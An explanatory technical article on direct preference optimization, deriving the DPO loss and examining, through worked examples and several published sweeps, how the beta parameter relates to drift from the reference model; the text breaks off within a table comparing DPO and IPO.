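# How far direct preference optimization drifts from its reference model despite the beta parameter

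## What is beta meant to do in DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score well. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs, much as one would train a classifier.

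RLHF and DPO both have a setting, beta, meant to control how far training moves the model from its starting point. In RLHF, beta multiplies a distance that the code estimates throughout training. DPO starts from the same formula, but the distance drops out during the algebra and only beta remains. Whether beta can still keep the model near its starting point depends on what the algebra assumes.

### Preference pairs and the penalty

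A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person or a model standing in for one) has marked as better. The better response is usually called the chosen response and the other the rejected response, terms that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) also use in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained models on three public collections that each hold between 36,000 and 160,000 training pairs.

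Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, and measure how far the trained model moves from it. Ideally, the reference model also wrote the responses in the preference pairs. When the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses, which brings the reference closer to the data.

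Suppose now that every response y to some prompt has a reward r(y), a number for how good it is. Write p(y) for the probability of y under the trained model and ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the model p that maximizes

(average reward of responses sampled from p) − beta × (distance of p from ref).

The distance is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Both use the log-ratio of a response, log(p(y)/ref(y)), which is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Reverse KL is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the trained model. Forward KL is the average of the negative log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model. Both are zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

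Reverse KL is large when the trained model often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write, and forward KL is large when the trained model hardly ever writes things that the reference model writes often. Estimating reverse KL also requires fresh samples from the current trained model, while forward KL can be estimated from a fixed set of the reference model's responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) centres its analysis on this second difference. The RLHF objective penalizes reverse KL, which is what "drift" means below.

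Rafailov and colleagues give the standard reasons for penalizing distance from the reference model. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a language model that drifts far from the reference can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

### From the objective to the loss

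The derivation is in the original paper, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, writes it out line by line. It begins by finding the best possible model for a given reward. Since reverse KL is an average over the trained model's own responses, both parts of the objective fit inside one average, and the task becomes to maximize the average of

r(y) − beta · log(p(y)/ref(y)).

Dividing by −beta turns this into minimizing the average of

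log( p(y) / [ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta)] ).

The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution and this is not yet a KL divergence. Dividing the expression by its sum, Z, gives a distribution, q(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence of p from q, minus log Z. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal model is therefore q, which is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

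As a recipe this is useless for language, because Z is a sum over every possible response. The trick in DPO is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = beta · log(q(y)/ref(y)) + beta · log Z.

DPO assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either response. If a's reward is higher by 1, the annotator prefers a 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Under this model annotators can disagree, as real ones do. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries, the raters agreed 65% of the time on one comparison and 87% on another.

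Now put the formula for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term beta · log Z, and the subtraction removes it. The probability of preferring a to b becomes σ(beta · margin), where the margin is the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b. The intractable sum has gone. What remains is to replace the unknown optimal model q by the model in training, p, and adjust p until it makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

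−log σ(beta · margin),

with the margin equal to the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training minimizes its average over all pairs. Computing it takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two models, and no sampling.

### Three responses, three values of beta

To see what beta does at the optimum, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. At beta 1, the formula multiplies the probability of A by e (about 2.72), which gives 1.36, and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing by the new total, 1.86, gives A a probability of 0.731. The other rows are calculated the same way.

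| Beta | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C | Margin of A over B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731, 0.161, 0.108 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.881, 0.072, 0.048 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00003, 0.00002 | 10 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

So beta works as intended here, because the optimal model lies further from the reference when beta is smaller. Each value in the margin column is the margin at the optimum, which equals the difference in reward divided by beta.

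A given beta does not correspond to a fixed distance from the reference model, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. In DPO, the scale of the rewards comes from how lopsided the annotators' choices are, so the same beta allows more drift on a dataset with clear-cut preferences than on one full of near-ties.

The two KL columns diverge at the bottom of the table. Reverse KL cannot exceed 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) in this example, because a model that always answers A has only doubled the probability of that response. Forward KL has no upper limit. The trained model has almost stopped producing B and C, which made up half of the reference model's output, and forward KL keeps growing as their probability approaches zero. The limit on reverse KL is low here because A had a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. For a response of 100 tokens (the word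 fragments in which language models write), each with probability 0.5, the limit is 69.

### Where the closeness comes from

The finished loss contains no KL term. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as implicit, entering only through the reference model's probabilities inside the margin. In the example, annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time whatever beta is. In every row, beta times the margin is 1 and the average loss on comparisons of A with B is about 0.58. The three models therefore fit the data equally well as measured by the loss, but their drift differs sixfold.

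At the start of training the model equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each pair in which the annotator chose A over B pushes A's margin up. No term in the loss grows with distance from the reference, so the only resistance comes from the 27% of annotators who chose B, whose pairs push A's margin down. The two effects balance when the margin reaches 1/beta. DPO keeps the model close to the reference only through this balance point, and does not enforce closeness at each training step. RLHF tries to enforce it at each step by subtracting beta times the log-ratio from the reward of every response the model samples.

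Lambert calls DPO's final KL distance "static", meaning that the dataset and beta determine it in advance and DPO steps directly to it. This is a fair account of the ideal solution, but an actual run takes many small steps and may stop before it converges. On imperfect data, it may converge to a different point or have no point to converge to.

### What the equivalence needs

DPO and the penalized objective therefore share an optimum under certain conditions, and beta means the same thing in both only to the extent that those conditions hold.

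The Bradley-Terry model must describe the annotators' choices with finite rewards. If annotators always choose A over B, no finite difference in reward reproduces their behaviour, and the loss has no minimum. For this reason, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that removing the learned reward model removes a source of regularization. There must also be enough data to estimate the preference probabilities. In the analysis in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the error of that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

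The responses in the data must cover the space of responses that the trained model could produce. If the pairs compared only A with B, getting the margin between them right would not determine the probability of C. Song and colleagues call this condition global coverage. When the reference model supplied the data, it means that the ratio p(y)/ref(y) must stay below some constant for every response y and every model p that training could return. They prove that DPO cannot be guaranteed to reach the optimum without it. This is a very strong requirement for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and some of them must have a reference probability below one in 10^470. If training could return any model, the constant would have to be at least 10^470.

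The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, including q. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that real networks have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. If some setting of the parameters expresses the true reward, DPO produces the same model as the penalized objective. Otherwise, DPO fits the nearest reward the parameters can express, and which reward is nearest depends on which pairs are common in the data.

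Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the trained model has a single adjustable parameter, so it can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. Most of the preference pairs compare the first response with the third. DPO fits those pairs by making the first response more likely, which makes the second, the best of the three, less likely. The average reward ends up lower than the reference model's. This happens even with unlimited, noise-free data and a large beta. A large beta can therefore keep a model near the reference without producing the solution that the objective describes.

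Finally, Yang and colleagues need the optimizer to return a model that is close, on average over the pairs, to the best model the network can express.

They also argue that the equivalence holds only if the optimal model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. That condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. For example, if the reference favours it by a factor of e^2 (about 7.4), the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and beta is 1, the optimal model still favours the rejected response by a factor of e. But the algebra above does not depend on this condition. Substituting the reward into the Bradley-Terry model is an identity whichever response the optimal model ranks higher, so with perfect data DPO still reaches the same model as the penalized objective. The condition distinguishes good shared targets from bad ones.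 When it fails, the penalty has worked as intended, but it has kept the model near a poor reference.

### Measuring drift

Researchers cannot determine the drift from the loss, so they measure it separately by sampling. Kruzhilov has the trained model write eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts, computes the log-ratio of each response, and averages the results. Kruzhilov calls this average "forward KL", but it is reverse KL in the terms used here because the samples come from the trained model. Rafailov and colleagues estimate the same kind of quantity every 100 training steps by adding up the KL divergences at each token in a response.

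These are noisy estimates. A true KL divergence is never negative, but in one of Kruzhilov's runs, where the model had barely moved, the estimate was −0.0033.

Differences in units are a larger source of confusion. A study may report drift per response or per token, and a response is hundreds of tokens long. One setting in Kruzhilov's experiments ended at 0.54 per token. Rafailov and colleagues set targets between 3 and 12 per response for the reinforcement-learning runs that they compared with DPO. Over a response of 300 tokens, 0.54 per token comes to about 160, far above those targets. Converting between the units requires knowing the lengths of the responses, which training itself may change. A model that learns to write twice as much at the same drift per token doubles its drift per response. Even in the same unit, figures from different prompts or sampling settings are only loosely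 comparable.

### Two readings of beta

The usual reading of beta follows from the objective: a larger beta means a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the trained model stays closer to it. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both describe it this way. Some papers describe beta in the opposite way. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trains three families of models at 13 values of beta and refers to larger values as "higher alignment pressure", meaning a stronger push to follow the preferences. A reader who applies a conclusion about "high beta" from one kind of paper to the other may get its meaning backwards.

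Pollanen suggests that beta is inversely related to closeness in the common derivations, and on this point the algebra is against the paper: the optimal margin is the reward difference divided by beta. But the reading has a real basis in the loss, where beta multiplies the margin and therefore multiplies the gradient too. The force with which a pair pushes its margin upward is

beta · σ(−beta · margin).

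At the start, when the margin is zero, this push equals beta/2, so it is ten times as strong at beta 1 as at beta 0.1. Kruzhilov checked the proportionality on a four-billion-parameter model and found that the size of the first gradient divided by beta stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of beta. The order reverses as the margin grows. By the time the margin reaches 10, the push at beta 1 is almost zero, while the push at beta 0.1 is still more than half its starting value and nearly 600 times the push at beta 1. A large beta makes training start hard and stop early, so it can look like pressure to follow the preferences during the first steps but a restraint when judged by the end point.

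The effect of beta also depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the factor of beta in the gradient acts like a change in the learning rate. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancels the factor almost entirely for beta between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range.

Beta is also ambiguous for a statistical reason. The Bradley-Terry model as written above fixes the noise in annotators' choices at one unit. Kruzhilov shows that if the noise can vary, the beta in the DPO loss is the penalty strength divided by the noise scale, and preference data alone cannot separate the two. Raising beta in the loss could equally mean a stricter penalty or an assumption that annotators are more decisive, so that a small margin is enough to explain their choices.

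## Does a larger beta keep trained models closer to the reference?

When researchers change only beta between training runs of the same model, the runs with a larger beta usually finish closer to the reference, at least for values between about 0.01 and 0.3. Below that range the relation can reverse. In one 2026 sweep, the model hardly moved at the smallest beta, where the restraint should have been weakest. Drift also depends on the learning rate, optimizer, training length and model size, so two runs with the same beta can end at very different distances from the reference.

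### The first sweeps

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report an early and broad set of measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They compared three losses, each a function of x, the product of beta and the margin. The DPO loss, −log σ(x), keeps falling as x grows. The IPO (identity preference optimization) loss, (x − 1)², is smallest when x is 1. The SLiC loss, max(0, 1 − x), is flat once x has passed 1. They tried seven values of beta for each size and loss, 63 combinations in all, and trained each for one epoch (one pass through the training data). GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

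Under all three losses, the KL at the end of training depended clearly on beta. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same beta, which is consistent with its finite target for the margin. Win rates first rose with KL and then fell, so the runs with the most room to drift did not have the highest win rates. This is overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. The curve resembles one that earlier work fitted to RLHF, in which quality follows d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are fitted constants. For DPO and related losses, this formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

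Rafailov and colleagues also saved four checkpoints during each epoch. Runs with a wide KL budget (a small beta) reached their best win rate after about 25% of the data, and then the KL kept rising while the win rate fell. So even at a fixed beta, the model's distance from the reference changes during training, and its final distance depends partly on how long the run lasts.

Model size also mattered. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the two larger models and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. The researchers saw similar humps with a different model, Gemma2-2B, and with a dataset of dialogues.

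A model can stay close to its reference and still change in undesirable ways. The same study regressed the log-ratio of sampled responses on their length to measure how much of the change in probability length alone explained. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. The proposed explanation is that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. If so, a large beta limits how far the model drifts but may make a larger share of that drift superficial. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the hump.

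### How small can beta usefully be?

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the best beta on two chat models of 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral and one from the Tulu 2 series. They trained for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They did not measure the KL of whole responses, but they reported how often the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which is indirect evidence of movement away from the reference. The starting models gave the chosen response the higher probability less than half the time. To reverse the order of a pair, training has to produce a margin larger than the reference model's preference for the rejected response.

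| Beta | Mistral: benchmark score | Mistral: chosen ranked higher | Tulu 2: benchmark score | Tulu 2: chosen ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

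The benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, and the scores here are corrected for length. The ranking columns rise steadily as beta falls, as the usual reading of beta would suggest. The AlpacaEval 2 scores peak at a beta of 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, and at the next lower beta Tulu 2 scores worse than it did before DPO. At 0.005, Tulu 2 ranks the training-style pairs better than at any other setting but can no longer write usable text.

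Changes to single tokens may explain part of this collapse. For each token in the vocabulary, Liu and colleagues averaged the change in log-probability between the reference and the trained Mistral model. Most tokens changed little, but a few changed enormously, and the share with large changes grew as beta fell. Among the frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker had the largest drop in log-probability, and the models with small beta did write longer answers. A change of −10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. A penalty on the average over whole responses can still allow a few changes of this size.

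The best beta also depends on the reference model. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the starting model but used a stronger model as the reference. The Mistral model did best with a later Mistral chat model as its reference, scoring 20.25, and Tulu 2 did best with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, scoring 11.17. In both cases the best beta was 1, which is 50 to 100 times the best value with the ordinary reference. Pairing Tulu 2 with the later Mistral model failed, and the output was degenerate at beta 0.1 and below. The researchers suggest that the two models need to be similar, for instance by having related base models, though they tried only four pairings. Because the model in this experiment starts at some distance from its reference, a larger beta no longer means staying near the starting point.

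Removing the reference from the loss gave a lower score than DPO at its best beta (12.84 against 16.25 for Mistral) and made answers about twice as long. So the reference model seems to stabilize training, even though the loss doesn't measure distance from it.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on Gemma-2-2B at beta 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, using dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and plotted win rate against KL. They compared it with TR-DPO, a variant that replaces or partly updates the reference model with the current model during training. Over the same four values of beta, TR-DPO drifted further than ordinary DPO. It also did not match the win rate of their own method, which adapts beta during training, at the same KL. Beta can only restrain movement away from the current reference, so if the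 reference moves too, the model can end up far from the original reference even with a large beta.

### Where the relation reverses

None of these sweeps went below a beta of 0.005, as far as their published settings show, and none reported KL on a fine grid. Kruzhilov did both in August 2026, using Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The training data was HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences over about 36,000 training pairs. Kruzhilov trained for six epochs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike Adam, does not rescale its steps. All 14 values of beta used the same learning rate.

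The table lists eight of them. Most rows are averages over several runs, but the last row comes from a single run. The final column is calculated with a formula explained below.

| Beta | KL per token | Average margin on held-out pairs | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 270 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 398 |
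| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

Drift from the reference model rises with beta up to about 0.0025, then falls. The KL was 0.83 per token at beta 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, so the smaller of these two betas went with more drift. But at beta 0.0005, usually read as the most permissive setting, the model stayed very close to the reference.

Above the value of beta where drift peaks, a larger beta keeps the trained model closer to the reference. In Kruzhilov's figures, the product of beta and KL stays between 0.0049 and 0.0058 as beta rises from 0.0075 to 0.075, so doubling beta roughly halves the drift over this range. The drift is still large, however. If responses run to 300 tokens, the peak corresponds to a KL of about 300 per response, and only the two largest betas in the sweep, 0.2 and 0.3, would bring the drift into the range of 3 to 12 that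 the original DPO paper set for its reinforcement-learning runs.

### Why a very small beta stops training

The loss gradient with respect to each pair's margin has magnitude beta · σ(−beta · margin). Under SGD, a small beta therefore lets the margin grow very large in principle but makes it grow slowly.

No run continues until the push is exactly zero. Batches differ at random, the learning rate shrinks toward the end, and the run finishes after a set number of steps. Kruzhilov sums up all of this in one number, a tolerance, and assumes that the margin stops growing once the push has fallen to that level:

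beta / (1 + exp(beta · margin)) = tolerance.

Solving for the margin gives

margin = (1/beta) · log(beta/tolerance − 1).

At the start the margin is zero and the push is beta/2. If beta is no more than twice the tolerance, the push is too weak from the first step, so the margin stays at zero. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, raising beta increases the logarithm in the formula but shrinks the factor 1/beta, and the margin rises at first and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero, with v = beta/tolerance − 1, gives log v = 1 + 1/v. This holds at v ≈ 3.59, so the margin is largest when beta is about 4.6 times the tolerance.

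In the HelpSteer3 sweep the peak lay between 0.0025 and 0.003. Dividing the midpoint by 4.6 puts the tolerance at about 0.0006 and the edge of the dead zone at 0.0012. Three values of beta show how the formula works:

- At beta 0.0015, beta/tolerance is 2.5. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.405, and dividing by 0.0015 gives a margin of 270.
- At beta 0.0025, the logarithm is that of 3.17, or 1.15, and the margin is 461.
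- At beta 0.01, the logarithm is that of 15.7, or 2.75, but the division is now by 0.01, and the margin falls back to 275.

The measured averages at these settings were 73, 152 and 75. The formula correctly predicts the rise and fall, with the first and last values nearly equal, but its values are off by a factor of three to four. This is not surprising, since the formula describes a single pair trained in isolation, while the measurement averages over 1,920 held-out pairs whose margins vary widely. A single correction factor would not fix the error, because at beta 0.3 the formula overshoots by less than a factor of two. The tolerance also comes from the same sweep the formula is meant to explain, so the agreement is a consistency check and not an independent test.

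At beta 0.001, the formula predicts no movement, but the KL still reached 0.35 per token, about a third of its peak. Random variation between batches can move a model even when the average update is negligible.

These figures also show how far the runs were from the ideal solution, where beta times the margin equals the difference in reward between two responses. That difference depends on the annotators and not on beta, so the product should stay constant as beta changes. In the measurements, it rises from about 0.008 at beta 0.0005 to 0.75 at 0.01 and 3.7 at 0.3. The optimizer strongly influenced where the runs stopped. One reason is that a typical dataset labels each pair only once. Without a second annotator who might disagree, only what the model learns from other pairs can limit that pair's margin.

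The margin does not determine the KL. The average margin was 28 at beta 0.001 and 29 at beta 0.04, but the KL was 0.35 and 0.13 respectively. The margin compares two fixed responses, while the KL is an average over the responses the trained model generates. Kruzhilov therefore reports that the two rose and fell together in this sweep but does not propose a general law.

### The same loss at different distances

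The loss is not a reliable sign of excessive drift across different values of beta, because it depends only on the product of beta and the margin. Models with the same loss can therefore have drifted by very different amounts, as in the earlier example with three responses.

Kruzhilov produced such cases on purpose by training pairs of runs in which the learning rate times beta was the same. At the start, the two margins in each pair of runs then grow at about the same speed, so the run with the larger beta has the larger product and the lower loss. It also reaches the point where its push fades sooner. The other run keeps going until its own product has caught up, by which time its margin is larger in proportion. These are the results after six epochs:

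| Data and model | Beta (learning rate) | Validation loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 (0.001) | 0.521 | 0.81 |
| | 0.02 (0.0005) | 0.522 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 (0.0002) | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| | 0.1 (0.0001) | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 (0.0003) | 0.662 | 0.72 |
| | 0.03 (0.0001) | 0.659 | 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 (0.003) | 0.661 | 4.06 |
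| | 0.015 (0.001) | 0.659 | 1.33 |

In the first three comparisons, the two runs' validation losses stayed within 0.01 of each other from the first epoch on, while their KL differed by factors of roughly 3, 10 and 6. In the fourth, the losses differed by up to 0.03 early on and matched only at the end, when both runs had drifted very far from the reference.

Of the two UltraFeedback runs with Qwen3-4B, the one that drifted further also produced the worse model, with a length-controlled win rate of 49% on AlpacaEval 2 against 62% for the other. Validation loss would not have helped anyone choose between them. In a larger 2024 sweep by Rafailov and colleagues, win rate across checkpoints was also not strongly related to the DPO loss or to the share of pairs that the model's log-ratios ranked correctly.

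The difference in KL can't be attributed to beta alone, because the learning rate also changed. In the HelpSteer3 sweep at a fixed learning rate, doubling beta roughly halved the KL. In the HelpSteer3 comparison here, beta doubled, the learning rate halved, and the KL fell tenfold. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because their batch sizes differed, but it suggests that the learning rate accounted for more of the fall than beta did.

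### What AdamW hides

Most DPO training uses AdamW, a common version of Adam. Adam rescales each step, which cancels the factor of beta in the gradient unless the gradients are so small that a constant in the divisor outweighs them. Adam adds this constant, usually 10^−8, to prevent division by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that, early in training, the constant outweighs the gradients when beta is below about 10^−5 for one model and 10^−6 for another. This threshold falls by several orders of magnitude as the gradients grow.

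Runs on UltraFeedback with AdamW agree with the estimate. At beta 10^−6 and below, the loss stayed near its starting value of log 2 and the model stayed near the reference. At beta 0.001 the model learned normally. So the dead zone still exists under AdamW, but only at beta values that nobody would use in practice. Strong gradient clipping (capping the size of the gradient) or a larger constant would raise the threshold.

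Once the leading beta cancels, training stops when σ(−beta · margin) = tolerance, so the final margin is a fixed number divided by beta. The peak disappears, and a smaller beta always allows a larger margin. With AdamW, beta therefore has its usual interpretation over the usual range. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta, which gives the same effect with any optimizer and does not move the loss's minimum. In eight pairs of runs with matched step sizes, results with the divided loss and the ordinary loss did not differ significantly on any benchmark. Dividing the loss by beta makes beta easier to interpret but does not by itself keep the model closer to the reference.

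### Fitting the results together

The earlier sweeps are broadly consistent with the 2026 one. In Kruzhilov's data, drift falls steadily as beta rises from 0.003 to 0.3. Liu and colleagues tried no value below 0.005, and Lee and colleagues none below 0.01, so both sweeps start above the point where that fall begins. The formula would produce the clear relation in the 2024 Pythia experiments if all seven beta values lay to the right of the peak, or if the optimizer had removed the peak.

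In Kruzhilov's model, the location of the peak also depends on the learning rate, because the tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate should halve the tolerance, and therefore also the edge of the dead zone and the beta at which drift is greatest. A beta of 0.002 is below the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep but would be above it at twice the learning rate. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with a second dense sweep.

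Longer training adds drift at any beta that allows learning. On UltraFeedback, the per-token KL of the run at beta 0.01 rose from 0.48 after one epoch to 0.81 after six. On HelpSteer3, the run at beta 0.05 went from 0.023 to 0.085 over the same period. Differences in data, model and learning rate can together affect drift more than a moderate change in beta does. The run on HH-RLHF at beta 0.015 ended further from its reference than any run in the HelpSteer3 sweep, including those with one-sixth the beta.

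A larger beta should reduce drift when everything else stays fixed and beta is not extremely small. The evidence is decent but comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the only dense sweep used LoRA and an optimizer that few people choose for DPO. Comparing beta between two training setups is much less informative about drift.

### Does it matter how training arrives at a given beta?

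At the ideal solution, the trained model depends only on the data, the reference and the final beta, so a run that switches to that beta partway through should produce the same model as one that uses it throughout. Pollanen tested this in January 2026 with two sets of Mistral-7B runs, using five random seeds for each set. One set trained at beta 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at beta 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more.

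The score was the difference in log-probability per token between right and wrong answers to a few logic questions, so a positive score means that the model gave the right answers a higher probability per token. The average was +0.29 for the direct route and −0.12 for the route through 0.02, with a p-value of 0.032. A test that makes fewer assumptions gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest it can give with five pairs of runs. Scores for following a required format also fell, from −0.76 to −1.02.

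Pollanen describes this as hysteresis, a lasting effect of having passed through a higher beta. But the second route was also twice as long, so the extra training could explain the result instead. The experiment had no control group trained for 400 steps at beta 0.01, which would have separated the two explanations. The formula for the push gives some reason to suspect the extra training. Lowering beta from 0.02 to 0.01 strengthens the push again on pairs whose margins had already grown large, so the second stage does more than repeat the first. The logic score rests on only three questions, and Pollanen did not measure KL, so we can't tell which set of models had drifted further. Results near beta 0.01 are also fragile. In Pollanen's main sweep, which used a single seed, the logic score was +0.16 at beta 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and +0.04 at 0.010.

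The route should also matter in a simpler sense, because raising beta halfway through a run can slow further drift but can't be relied on to bring the model back. For a pair whose label nothing contradicts, the push on the margin can approach zero but never becomes negative. If a run at a small beta has already produced a large margin, switching to a large beta makes the push fade but does not reverse it. Only conflicting evidence from other pairs can bring the margin down again.

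### The values of beta that people use

Zephyr and Tulu 2, two open chat models from 2023, both used a beta of 0.1, as Liu and colleagues note. Liu and colleagues found that 0.01 to 0.02 worked better in their own experiments. By 2025 Lee and colleagues were using 0.01 for Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, because an earlier comparison of methods had found it the best setting for DPO. Betas at the lower end of the usual range have come into use because models trained with them score better on chat benchmarks, but those models also drift further from the reference. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, lowering beta from 0.075 to 0.01 raised the KL from 0.07 to 0.54 per token.

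Comparing such values requires checking whether the loss is length-normalized. The DPO loss in the sweeps above uses the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Some variants, such as SimPO (which also drops the reference model), divide that sum by the number of tokens. Their beta therefore multiplies a per-token average, which is hundreds of times smaller than the sum for a response of ordinary length. If both responses in a pair have 300 tokens, a beta of 3 in a length-normalized version of DPO gives the same loss as a beta of 0.01 in the ordinary one. A reader who didn't know about the normalization could mistake the first for a penalty 300 times as strict.

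## Why does the penalty fade when preferences are nearly certain?

Beta can restrain a model only while the difference in reward between responses is finite. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model makes that difference infinite, and no finite beta can offset it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) criticizes DPO on this point and proposes IPO as the remedy. The paper is right about the solution DPO moves toward on such data, but there is less evidence on whether real training runs get anywhere near it.

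### What DPO maximizes

Azar and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in October 2023, the same year as the DPO paper. They start from a more general objective than the one behind RLHF. It does not mention rewards at all, only the probability that one response beats another:

(average of Ψ(probability that y beats y′)) − beta × (reverse KL of p from ref).

Here y comes from the trained model p, y′ comes from the source of the dataset's responses, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The optimum has the same form as before, with the average of Ψ over y′ replacing the reward.

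DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a beats b are r(a) − r(b). Averaging this difference over the opponents of a response y therefore gives the reward of y minus a constant, which cancels in the rescaling. So the general objective with log-odds, the RLHF objective and the DPO loss all have the same optimum.

Maximizing log-odds gives heavy weight to small gains in win probability near 100%, where the log-odds become infinite. Raising a response's win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, almost six times as much, though only nine more annotators in a thousand prefer the response.

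### Two responses and a uniform reference

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. DPO's optimal margin is the log-odds divided by beta, so the better response gets probability σ(log-odds/beta). The table shows this probability for two values of beta, along with the corresponding IPO values, which are derived below.

| Annotators who prefer the better response | DPO, beta 1 | DPO, beta 10 | IPO, beta 1 | IPO, beta 10 |
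|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 99.9999% | 0.999999 | 0.799 | 0.622 | 0.512 |
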